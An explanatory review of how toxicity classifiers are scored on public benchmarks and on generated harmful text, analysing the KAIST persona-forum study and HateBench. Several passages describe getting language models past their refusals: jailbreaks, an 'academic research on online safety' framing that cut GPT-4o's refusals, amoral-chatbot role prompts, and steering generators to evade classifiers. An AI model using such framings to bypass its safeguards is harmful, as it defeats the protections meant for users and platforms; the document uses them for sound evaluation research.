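# Testing toxicity classifiers on generated harmful text and on public benchmarks

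## Toxicity classifiers, their test sets and how they are scored

A toxicity classifier estimates how harmful a piece of text is. The output is usually a number between 0 and 1, but sometimes only a word such as "unsafe". Online platforms use classifiers to hide comments or queue them for human moderators. Language model developers use them to clean training data, screen prompts and check replies before anyone reads them. The meanings of "toxic" and "harmful" vary between classifiers. Some flag ordinary rudeness, while others flag only hatred of particular groups.

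Researchers test a classifier by running it on texts that are already labeled. For years, nearly all of those texts came from public test sets, which are published collections of mostly human writing. Researchers can now also have a language model (the generator) write harmful texts and collect them into a generated test set. Classifiers often score quite differently on the two kinds of test set. The gap is the score on a public test set minus the score on a generated one, so a positive gap means that the classifier did worse on the generated texts. To interpret the gap, it helps to know what the classifier returns, who wrote the test texts and what the score counts.

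### The classifiers, and which of them are still available

Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017, was the default toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. A user sends a short text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that people would probably leave the conversation. The API also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

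Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. From January, nobody will be able to run Perspective on a new test set, generated or otherwise, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 existing datasets.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so according to Hartmann and colleagues, a score reflects the model's confidence under an even split that no real platform has. They dispute the usual explanation, quoted by a developer on GitHub, that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 people in 10 would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers re-scored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of text snippets from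 the web, with a later version, around 10,000 snippets moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. A difference between an old published Perspective score on a public test set and a new score on generated texts may therefore come from changes to the model rather than from the texts.

OpenAI's moderation models are also free. OpenAI shut down the older text-moderation models on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced their replacement, omni-moderation, which is built on GPT-4o. It is still available and was not on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements in mid-November 2026.

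According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the service returns an overall yes or no for each text, plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. The definitions are narrower than Jigsaw's. Hate requires a target such as a race, religion or disability, so OpenAI classes hateful remarks about chess players as harassment. The company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the classifier's training data included synthetic examples, which matters for any test with generated text.

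Other classifiers are small general language models that a team has fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled comments. Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most used open one. Its basic version is a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and its training comments come from a public competition run by Jigsaw. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists two sister models based on later Jigsaw competitions. Detoxify's outputs are similar to Perspective's, with scores for toxicity, insult, threat and so on. Anyone can download it, and Unitary also offers hosted access, as Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* explains. Because the labels came from Jigsaw, the model reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, swearing gets a toxic score whatever the author meant by it.

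Guard models, the newest kind of toxicity classifier, are language models trained to label a prompt or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard, which writes its verdict as text and, when the verdict is "unsafe", adds the categories that the prompt or reply falls under. A user who wants a number instead can take the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word and set a threshold on it, as Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes. Many guard models also let the user supply a written policy that defines what counts as harm, so two studies that use the same model with different policies have in effect tested two classifiers.

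Toxicity classifiers are easy to obtain. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* still offered a hosted trial of the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 in August 2026, and downloaded copies of an open guard model keep working whatever its maker decides. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) grades texts by level of risk as well as by category. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* added a small open model in 2026.

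### Who wrote the test texts

Harmful text is rare. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. At that rate, a team that labels a random sample must label more than thirty harmless posts for each hateful one. Most teams have therefore used keyword search, which means they label only posts that contain words from a list of hate words.

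When posts are collected by keyword search, hateful posts without a listed word never reach the annotators. A program that only looked for the listed words would catch every hateful post in such a test set, since every post in the set contains one. Narrow searches can also overrepresent individual users. In one widely used dataset, 31% of the posts are hateful, a high yield, but a single user wrote 96% of the racist ones.

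Instead of selecting tweets by keyword, Rahman and colleagues used pooling, a method from research on search engines. They trained five kinds of model on five earlier hate speech datasets and ran all the resulting models over a large random sample of tweets. They pooled every tweet that any model scored above a low threshold, then drew tweets at random from the pool for people to label. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, and existing classifiers did much worse on this new dataset than on the older ones. However, a form of hate that none of the earlier datasets contained is unlikely to enter the pool.

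Their examples also show that whether a text counts as hateful depends heavily on the definition. One tweet they count as hateful, which a keyword search would miss, mocks Republicans for achieving nothing while in control of all three branches of government. Many readers would consider that political criticism. It could not count as hate under OpenAI's categories, because party membership is not on the list of protected attributes. A classifier that does not flag the tweet may therefore be missing subtle hate or correctly applying a different definition.

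Other teams take comments or whole conversations from particular forums, such as Reddit or Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The topics and styles of abuse in the test set then depend on the forum. Some test sets are labelled by software rather than people. The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are Perspective scores, so a classifier that does well on it agrees with Perspective, even where Perspective is wrong.

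Some public test sets were written for the purpose, although studies that compare them with generated text tend to describe them as real-world or naturally collected. CONAN, which several such studies include, pairs hateful messages with replies that counter them, all written by experts for the dataset. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, class both CONAN and its successor MT-CONAN as expert-led curation. They measured the variety of eight public sets and found that CONAN's texts were the most similar to one another. They also ran four classifiers on six hate and abuse sets, and CONAN was the easiest. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of forbidden requests that researchers use to test guard models, are also purpose-written. Many studies are therefore comparing human and model writing that was all produced for testing.

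Studies also cover some kinds of harm more than others. Harm can be explicit, as in slurs, swearwords or open threats, or implicit, when sarcasm, euphemism or shared background knowledge carries the meaning. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians and Offenders*, reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content and found that most concentrate on slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label and benchmark.

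Generated test sets vary at least as much, because there are many ways to get harmful text out of a model:

- Ask for it in a plain prompt, as the researchers behind the HateBench dataset did.
- Show the generator a handful of examples and let it continue in the same vein (ToxiGen, from 2022, is the standard case).
- Add a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its own refusals.
- Start from a few seed texts and have the generator vary their topic and context.
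- Fine-tune an open model on toxic text until it writes more of it.
- Give the generator an invented user profile and have it comment in a real forum thread, which is the method of Lee and colleagues.
- Steer the generator with the classifier's own scores, so that it writes what the classifier misses.

There is no reason to expect the same result from all of these. A generator given a plain prompt may well produce typical hate speech, while one steered by a classifier will, by design, produce text that the classifier mislabels.

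### What the scores count

Every score starts from four counts. A harmful text that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and a harmful text that it lets through is a false negative (FN). A harmless text that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a harmless text that it lets through is a true negative (TN). From these:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
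- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average of the two that stays low if either is low.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all texts, the share of texts that it gets right.

All five depend on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged. If a user lowers the threshold, recall rises or stays the same, and so does the false positive rate. Researchers commonly use 0.5, and the developer who answered the question on GitHub suggested starting at 0.7. The same threshold need not be equally strict for two classifiers. Perspective's scores are based on the assumption that half of all texts are toxic, whereas OpenAI calibrated its scores to reflect how likely a text is to fall in a category, so a study that applies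 one threshold to both does not compare them on equal terms.

Some classifiers have labels that leave the tester to choose a threshold. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, so the tester must decide whether to count controversial texts as safe or unsafe. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) scored the model both ways in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Counting controversial texts as unsafe gave 84% recall and 69% precision. Counting them as safe lowered recall to 47%, raised precision to 89% and moved the model from first to tenth place among fourteen.

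Average precision (AP) scores a classifier without requiring a choice of threshold. It averages the precision at each step as the threshold is lowered from its highest value, weighting each step by the recall gained: AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at step n. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that ranks texts at random scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set, which is about 0.5 if half are harmful and 0.01 if one in a hundred is. OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, but without the share of each category in the test data, readers cannot tell how much of that difference is due to the model.

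**Accuracy on harmful texts alone.** Many generated test sets contain no harmless texts, so FP and TN are both zero and accuracy equals TP / (TP + FN), which is recall. A program that flags every text would therefore score 100% accuracy. The false positive rate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, and precision is 100% if the classifier flags at least one text.

Lee and colleagues ran the classifiers on harmful generated comments at a threshold of 0.2, well below the usual 0.5, and reported the share caught as accuracy. The low scores are more striking because the low threshold should have helped the classifiers. But the figures don't show how many ordinary forum comments the classifiers would have flagged at 0.2, which a moderator would want to know before using one.

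**The share of harmful texts.** Recall and the false positive rate each concern only one kind of text, so mixing in more harmless texts of the same sort leaves both alone. Precision does change. Write p for the prevalence (the share of texts that are harmful), r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Take a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and give it 100,000 texts.

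| Share that is harmful | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 14.1% (the pooled tweets) | 11,280 | 4,295 | 72% | 0.76 |
| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% | 0.47 |
| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% | 0.18 |

Every row describes the same classifier. On a balanced test set, 94% of its flags are correct. On a platform where 0.7% of posts are harmful, nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. For even half of its flags to be correct there, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.6%. Accuracy does not show this problem. It is about 95% in the last row, while a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.3%.

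The same effect occurs in published evaluations. Harsh and colleagues tested their fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts, where they labelled a text unsafe if Perspective had scored it above 0.5. When they raised this cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the whole collection fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 0.965 to 0.338, although the model's answers had not changed. Prevalence accounts for only part of the drop in precision. Raising the cutoff also relabels mildly toxic texts as safe, so some flags that had counted as correct become false alarms.

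The same team ranks the models by recall because it considers a missed harmful text worse than a false alarm. This makes for a poor ranking, even though the team may be right about which error is worse. Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 84%, but by the team's published counts it also flagged about 46% of the texts labelled safe. A program that flagged every text would have come first with 100%. Because 54.7% of the texts in this collection are unsafe, that program would also have reached an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the fourteen models.

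Recall at a stated threshold is the safest measure for comparing public and generated test sets, provided that the false positive rate on harmless texts of the same style is reported with it. Precision, F1 and average precision can all differ between two test sets just because one has a larger share of harmful texts.

### Fragile classifier or narrow test set

Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful texts in a public test set and 45% of those in a generated one. One possible explanation is that the classifier recognizes harm in familiar wording but misses the same kind of harm in other words or in the smoother style of a language model. In that case it lacks robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps its performance on texts that differ from those used to build and test it.

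Another reading is that the public test set is at fault. Suppose 90% of its harmful texts are explicit and 10% implicit, and the classifier catches 95% of the explicit ones and 45% of the implicit ones. Its overall recall is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the generated test set is entirely implicit, recall on it is 45%, a gap of 45 points, even though the classifier is just as weak on implicit harm in the public set. The public set contains too little implicit harm for anyone to notice that weakness. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which a test set contains the kinds of harmful text that a classifier will receive in use.

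The remedy is different training if the classifier is fragile and new texts if the test set has poor coverage. Until those texts are added, even a good classifier's score on the test set is hard to trust. Both faults can be present at once, and wrong labels or a different threshold can also add to the gap in scores, so a careful stress test separates the contribution of each cause.

A classifier's scores can differ widely between test sets even when none of the text is generated. The classifiers that did so much worse on the pooled tweets of Rahman and colleagues were still being tested on human posts from the same platform. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, the five best guard models caught at least 99% of the unsafe prompts in HarmBench and between 62% and 80% of those in RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen3Guard caught all 103 HarmBench prompts but only 55% of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, although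 both sets consist of forbidden requests and the other four models caught every StrongREJECT prompt. Since one classifier's scores on two public test sets can differ by 45 points, a gap of that size between a public and a generated set is weak evidence that the gap arose because the text was generated.

The gap between scores on generated and public text does not always go in the same direction. Classifiers scored lower on comments from Lee and colleagues' simulated forum users than on public test sets, but in HateBench they scored higher on generated hate speech than on human posts. Differences in the mix of harms could produce both results. In Harsh and colleagues' collection, Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent prompts and 12% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small fine-tuned model, caught 19% and 92%. The profane texts come largely from RealToxicityPrompts and the violent ones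 largely from elsewhere, so the source of the texts, rather than the type of harm, may explain some of the contrast. If a generated test set had more violence and less swearing than the public one, Llama Guard would score higher on it than on the public set, and EthicalEye would score lower.

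## Generated comments from simulated forum users: classifiers score lower

Lee and colleagues at KAIST had language models pose as Reddit users and write harmful replies to real threads. They ran four classifiers on these replies and on eight public test sets. On average, the classifiers caught about 31% of the generated abuse. They caught 63% of the abusive comments in CADD, a set of human-written Reddit comments, and between 69% and 94% of the harmful texts in five other public sets. The team also generated trolling, comments meant to provoke people or derail a discussion. The classifiers caught 13.5% of it, compared with 24% and 29% of the comments in two sets of human-written trolling.

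The gap on abuse therefore ranges from 32 to 63 points, depending on the public set used for comparison. The smaller gaps deserve more weight than the larger ones, which mean little because the texts being compared differ in far more than who wrote them.

### From persona to comment

Each simulated user has a two-part persona, and one part is an identity profile. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 of these profiles, 1,000 each for newcomers, regular users and longtime users. The prompts each included a Reddit thread for inspiration and the names of a few subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that the user visits, which the researchers drew at random from a list of 30,472. A profile gives a username, account age, biography, areas of knowledge and usual comment length. For instance, PixelPioneer is a 27-year-old freelance graphic designer from Toronto who likes role-playing games and is mostly online late in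 the evening.

The other half is a harmful strategy, which consists of a name, a short description and some example comments. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Counter-Responses*, had sorted 875 troll comments from Reddit into six strategies. The trolling experiment reuses all six, and the 875 comments, known as ELF-HP, serve as one of its two human comparison sets. The strategies are:

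- Aggression: insults, or hostility without any apparent reason.
- Shocking: open provocation on topics such as religion, race or someone's personal suffering.
- Endangering: harmful advice that looks like help.
- Antipathy: veiled provocation, or sarcasm about a controversial topic.
- Hypocriticism: picking on grammar, or on faults that the critic shares.
- Digression: pulling the discussion onto something irrelevant.

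ELF-HP classes aggression, shocking and endangering as overt trolling and the rest as covert.

For the abuse experiment, the team used four categories based on CADD: profanity aimed at nobody, derogatory remarks about a person or group, hate speech with a target, and hate speech without one. The last is an odd category to request, because CADD's definition of hate speech excludes it. *A Large-scale Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset with Multifaceted Labels from Reddit* (Song, Ryu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CADD, defines hate speech as an attack on people with a particular identity.

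The researchers paired profiles with strategies at random. They gave each pair to a generator along with a real thread and asked for a harmful reply to the last comment, in language that suited the user, the strategy and the thread. They also told it that Reddit users rarely use emojis. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-Llama 70B each generated 3,000 comments.

In one thread, a user asks why K-pop stars have such similar Instagram usernames, and another says they kind of prefer it that way. The generator compared the usernames to the stars' plastic surgery when simulating a fan of 1990s pop culture with the antipathy strategy. It compared them to the naming habits of North Korean hackers when simulating a military history enthusiast with the shocking strategy. Both replies are unpleasant but contain no swearwords.

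### Recall by classifier and generator

The four classifiers were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and the first two versions of Llama Guard. A comment counted as caught if the classifier's score exceeded 0.2. For OpenAI's model, a score above 0.2 in any one of seven categories was enough. For Llama Guard, the score was the probability of the word "unsafe".

The table gives recall on abuse in percent. The figures for the generated comments are averages over five runs, so GPT-4o's is slightly below the 31.1% in the paper's main results.

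| Classifier | CADD (human) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 50.3 | 20.3 | 45.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 43.8 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.4 | 36.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 |
| Perspective | 90.2 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| Average | 63.2 | 30.5 | 45.9 | 34.5 |

The average score varies by as much as 15 points depending on which model generated the comments, nearly half of the overall gap. On Llama 3.1's comments, Llama Guard 1 came within five points of its score on CADD, and OpenAI's model came within nine. Llama Guard 2 alone accounts for half of the remaining gap on Llama 3.1's comments.

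On the other public sets, average recall was 94% for CONAN, 93% for MT-CONAN, 91% for Qian-Gab (hate speech from Gab), 78% for Qian-Reddit (hate speech from Reddit) and 69% for COVID-HATE (anti-Asian hate from the pandemic). The main results table lists 83.89% for Qian-Reddit, but the four scores in that column average 78.28%, matching the appendix. The error remains in Lee and colleagues' conference version of July 2026, but it doesn't change the order of the sets.

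The results for trolling, again in percent, include ELF22, an older set of human troll comments:

| Classifier | ELF22 (human) | ELF-HP (human) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.9 | 30.6 | 18.3 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Perspective | 44.0 | 48.6 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
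| Average | 24.2 | 28.7 | 13.5 | 18.2 | 11.9 |

Perspective accounts for much of this gap. It caught almost half of the comments in ELF-HP but only 16% to 24% of the generated ones, whereas Llama Guard 2's detection rate never fell by more than four points. A likely reason is that human trolls use ruder words than the generators do, although the paper has no count of swearwords to confirm it. OpenAI's model caught as large a share of Llama 3.1's trolling as of ELF22.

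The two Llama Guard models make up half of every average, and both are old. Llama Guard 1 dates from 2023, and Meta has since released versions 3 and 4. The team does not say which version of OpenAI's model it used. It consulted OpenAI's documentation in July 2025, when the company still offered both its older text models and omni-moderation. Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat the part of the experiment that shows the widest gap on trolling.

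The missing false positive rate is a particular problem when recall is this low. Llama Guard 1 flagged 5.7% of GPT-4o's trolling. If it also flags 5% of ordinary Reddit comments at a threshold of 0.2, it hardly distinguishes trolling from ordinary comments, and the difference between 5.7% and ELF-HP's 21.6% may come from rude wording rather than trolling. The researchers could have checked this with the 11,899 CADD comments that annotators judged not to be abusive, or with the harmless comments they had generated for another part of the study.

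### How well the team checked the labels

Low recall is a fault only if the missed comments are harmful. To check this, Lee and colleagues showed five annotators 100 of GPT-4o's comments, with their threads. Half were trolling, and half came from personas instructed to be helpful and non-toxic. The majority vote matched the intended label for 96 of the 100 comments, so most annotators judged at least 46 of the 50 trolling comments harmful. Individual annotators matched it 88.8% of the time on average.

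That is decent evidence that GPT-4o produced recognizable trolling, but the annotators' task was easy. They had to tell trolls from deliberately helpful users, and most ordinary forum comments are neither trolling nor deliberately helpful. The team did not ask them about comments from the other two generators.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged larger samples and called about 97% of the persona comments harmful. But GPT-4o had written some of the comments it judged, and the paper does not report how often either model calls an ordinary comment harmful.

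Both checks concerned trolling, and the paper reports no similar check for the generated abuse, which is more open to doubt because the generators often refused to write it. GPT-4o refused every request at first. After the researchers began the prompt by saying that the comments were for academic research on online safety, GPT-4o refused 43.5% of requests, Llama 3.1 17.3% and DeepSeek-Llama 8.5%.

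The paper does not say whether the team removed the refusals before running the classifiers. If the refusals stayed in and no classifier flagged them, the scores for GPT-4o are far too low. OpenAI's classifier, for example, would have caught 66% of the comments GPT-4o actually wrote instead of 37%, nearly matching its 68% on CADD.

The published numbers suggest that the team removed the refusals. Perspective flagged 65.55% of the GPT-4o set in the main results, but GPT-4o complied with only 56.5% of the requests, so if the refusals had been left in, Perspective would have had to flag some of them. The decimals also fit a set without refusals. A refusal rate of 43.5% means 1,305 refusals in 3,000 attempts, which leaves 1,695 comments. The four classifiers' scores in the main results correspond to 13, 353, 630 and 1,111 comments out of 1,695, while no whole number of comments out of 3,000 gives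 65.55%. An average over several runs could produce the same decimals, so this is not proof. Counting the refusals in the public dataset would help settle the question.

Removing refusals leaves only the abuse that GPT-4o did write, which is probably milder than the abuse it refused to write and milder than what people post. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may have kept the generators from writing openly aggressive comments. Llama Guard 2's results are consistent with this. It flagged 10% of GPT-4o's trolling but less than 1% of its abuse, although abuse should be easier to detect. The trolling does include dangerous advice, which a guard model may be more likely to flag. Some of the comments generated as abuse may have been so mild that a classifier was right not to flag them.

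But refusals can't fully explain the lower scores. DeepSeek-Llama refused least often, yet the classifiers caught only 34.5% of its abuse, a much smaller share than for Llama 3.1. A model can also partly comply, by writing a weak insult when the prompt asked for hate speech, and refusal rates don't count such cases.

### Harm that the classifiers were not built to flag

The study counts a comment as harmful if it directly or indirectly undermines people's safety, dignity or ability to take part in a discussion in good faith. This includes hate speech and threats, as well as misleading other users or repeatedly changing the subject. GPT-4o sorted the generated trolling into types, including plot spoilers, nitpicking and turning the conversation to oneself.

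The classifiers use narrower definitions than ELF-HP does. Neither Jigsaw's definition of toxicity nor OpenAI's list of categories mentions changing the subject. In one of ELF-HP's examples of digression, a user replies to a question about favourite cuts of steak by saying they don't eat steak and prefer crab, then asks which country the other person is from. A moderation tool that flagged this comment at any threshold would be useless on a food forum, but a classifier that doesn't flag it gets a lower score.

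If the researchers used the six strategies equally often, about half of the generated trolling is covert. A classifier that perfectly applied its own definition of toxicity might then flag little more than half of the comments. A recall of 13.5% is still low by comparison, but the missed 86.5% may not all be errors under that definition.

There is a case for the broader definition. In *Trawling for Trolling*, Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) treat trolling as a kind of offensive content and argue that datasets for detecting such content contain too little trolling. Trolls drive people away from forums, and moderators may well want to catch them. The low scores are therefore useful to anyone who planned to use Perspective or Llama Guard against trolls, but they don't show that either classifier is bad at detecting toxicity.

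The mismatch between trolling and the classifiers' categories can explain why recall is below 30% on both human and generated comments, but not, by itself, why it is lower on the generated ones. It could explain that difference if the generated set contained more trolling outside those categories, but the mix of requested strategies suggests that it does not. About 60% of ELF-HP is covert, compared with roughly half of the generated comments if the strategies were drawn evenly. The paper does not break recall down by strategy, which would show whether the generated "aggression" is as aggressive as the human kind.

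### Thread context

A comment's score can depend on the text submitted with it. For the generated comments and ELF-HP, the team put the subreddit's name, the title and the post before the comment and submitted everything as one text. They submitted CADD comments with their title and post, and comments from the two Qian sets with the preceding conversation. For sets without thread information, they submitted each text on its own. These sets include CONAN, on which the classifiers scored highest.

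When a classifier scores a comment together with its context, an innocent post may dilute a short nasty comment, and a crude post may get a mild reply flagged. In ELF-HP, the average comment is 98 characters long, or 290 with context, so about two-thirds of the text the classifier scored was background. CONAN's 94% and the 31% for generated abuse therefore come from different tasks, the first on isolated hate messages and the second on comments inside a longer text.

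Nobody scored the same comments with and without context, so the size of the effect in this study is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who trained three language models on CADD with and without the title and post. With context, F1 for telling abusive comments from harmless ones rose from 0.886 to 0.890 for the best model and by 0.002 or 0.003 for the other two. When the models named the type of abuse, F1 rose by about 0.01. These effects are small, but the models had learned from thousands of examples how a comment relates to its post. A classifier that treats the whole input as one person's writing could respond quite differently.

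The available context also differs between sets that seem to match. Each generated comment replies to the last comment in its thread, but the paper's input format has no field for that comment. CADD and ELF-HP consist of top-level comments, which reply to the post itself, and the classifiers did receive the post. In the K-pop thread, a classifier would have had to score a reply that begins with surprise at someone's preference without seeing the remark it answers. The annotators and the two judge models had the whole thread, which may explain part of the gap between their verdicts and the classifiers'.

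### The fairest human comparisons

CADD is the best available comparison for the generated abuse, and ELF-HP for the generated trolling. In both, the human comments come from the site that the generators imitate, the categories are broadly the same, and the classifiers received a title and post with each comment. The KAIST laboratory that produced the study also built CADD, ELF-HP and ELF22, so the study uses their definitions.

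The other comparisons reveal little about generated text. For example, MT-CONAN, one of the "human" sets, is partly machine-written. To create it, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, had a language model write new samples, which experts then reviewed or edited. The classifiers caught 93% of MT-CONAN, so machine authorship alone does not explain why the KAIST comments were hard to catch.

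ELF22 is a weaker comparison than ELF-HP because of its labels. *ELF22* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2022) collected top-level comments that Reddit users had voted down to a score between −2 and −15. Annotators were asked whether each comment was overt or covert trolling, and the paper describes no option for comments that were neither. One comment labeled as overt trolling calls a post cringe and suggests deleting it. The ELF-HP team later examined 100 random downvoted comments and judged that 78 were not trolling. ELF22 therefore probably contains many comments that were merely unpopular. Classifiers are right not to flag those, so their recall on the actual trolling in ELF22 is likely to be higher than 24%, which would widen the gap.

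It is also unclear how much of each ELF22 thread the classifiers received. Lee, Na and colleagues publish every comment with its subreddit, title and post, but the 2026 study does not list ELF22 among the datasets for which it used this context.

ELF-HP has better labels because its annotators could skip comments that were not trolling. However, GPT-3.5 selected the candidates they saw, so the human-written comments may be more obvious trolling than average. Average recall is 10 to 17 points lower on the generated comments than on ELF-HP, depending on the generator.

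CADD has a different bias, towards explicit language. Song and colleagues searched Reddit for abusive comments using a list of offensive words. The list also contains neutral words such as "black" and "remains", but just over half of the abusive comments in CADD are profanity with no target. The generated comments did not have to contain a listed word, so the search method may explain some of the gap of 17 to 33 points between CADD and the generated abuse.

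The difference in categories probably matters less. If categories were drawn evenly, only a quarter of the abuse requests would ask for untargeted profanity and half would ask for hate speech. Less swearing could well lower Perspective's recall. But it should raise Llama Guard's, judging by Harsh and colleagues' tests, in which a Llama Guard model missed most profanity. Llama Guard 2's recall instead fell from 44% to below 10% for all three generators.

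CADD labels whether each comment contains profanity and whether its abuse is implicit, so the team could have made a more closely matched comparison between implicit human comments and implicit generated ones. If the gap disappeared, its cause would be the public sets' poor coverage of implicit abuse rather than anything peculiar to generated text.

### Contamination and diversity as explanations

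Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why classifiers do better on the public sets. The models may have been trained on those texts (contamination), or the sets may be too uniform and therefore predictable. The study does not test for contamination. Scoring new human comments would have been a simple check, since these would not have been in the training data either. The experiment's threads came from an archive of real Reddit discussions, so human replies were available, though older ones might also have been in the training data. Contamination also fits poorly as the main cause because the classifiers missed three-quarters of ELF22, a set of human trolling that has been public since 2022.

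The team measured diversity in several ways. They converted every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the average distance between pairs. The generated comments scored 0.920, far above CONAN's 0.599 and slightly above CADD's 0.893. ELF-HP scored 0.923 and ELF22 0.932, so by this measure human trolling is at least as varied as generated trolling. A lack of variety therefore can't be why the classifiers caught roughly twice as much of the human trolling.

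The generated set did cover the largest area on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings (152, against 135 for ELF-HP). But that area depends only on the outermost comments, and the mapping method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances reliably.

There is no general reason to expect a varied test set to be harder, because recall is an average over individual texts. On a thousand copies of one comment, a classifier's recall would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether it detects that comment. A more varied set is more likely to include comments the classifier misses, but it can equally add easy ones.

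In the study's embedding maps, many of the generated comments that the classifiers missed lie close to ones that they caught, which casts further doubt on the idea that the comments are hard because they are new. Lee and colleagues take this closeness as a sign that subtle differences in intent and context matter. They may be right, but embeddings of this sort largely reflect topic, so two comments about the same video game will be neighbours even if only one is abusive.

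Personas add variety. With them, GPT-4o's trolling contained 6,902 different words instead of 4,707, and its comments repeated one another less. Without them, its replies to any one thread were much alike. The paper says the ratio of different words to total words also rose for every generator, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.078 to 0.066, as one would expect with more text.

The paper lacks classifier scores for the comments written without personas, though the team had already generated these comments for the diversity analysis. Running the four classifiers on them would have shown whether personas make harmful comments harder to catch, or whether GPT-4o's trolling gets past the classifiers just as easily without them.

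## Hate speech from simple prompts: classifiers score higher than on human posts

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, ran eight classifiers on the texts and compared the scores with those on human posts. Unlike with the KAIST comments, all eight classifiers did better on the generated texts, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 on the human posts.

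The KAIST study also tested two of the classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation model. In HateBench they caught 87% and 90% of the hateful texts, well above their recall on abuse from any of the KAIST generators. The teams' different scores and thresholds may explain part of the difference, but the teams also prompted their generators in very different ways.

### Six requests and two jailbreaks

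HateBench uses six prompts, without personas or forum threads. Three ask the generator to say something toxic, harmful or negative about a group, and the other three ask for something good, something positive or just "something". The researchers sent each prompt on its own and inside each of two jailbreaks, and repeated everything three times. The generators were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). Together they produced 11,016 answers.

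Three researchers labelled the answers using the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks and demeaning language based on someone's identity. Two people read each answer, and a third voted when they disagreed. After dropping 3,178 refusals, the team had 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. The labellers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These labels are much stronger evidence than the KAIST study's check of 100 comments, and the 4,197 non-hateful texts make it possible to count false alarms.

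The requests are simple, but 91% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken prompts. Both jailbreaks are instructions to play an amoral chatbot that uses more than two swearwords in every sentence. Jailbroken requests for praise include the same instructions, so many of the harmless texts are compliments full of swearwords.

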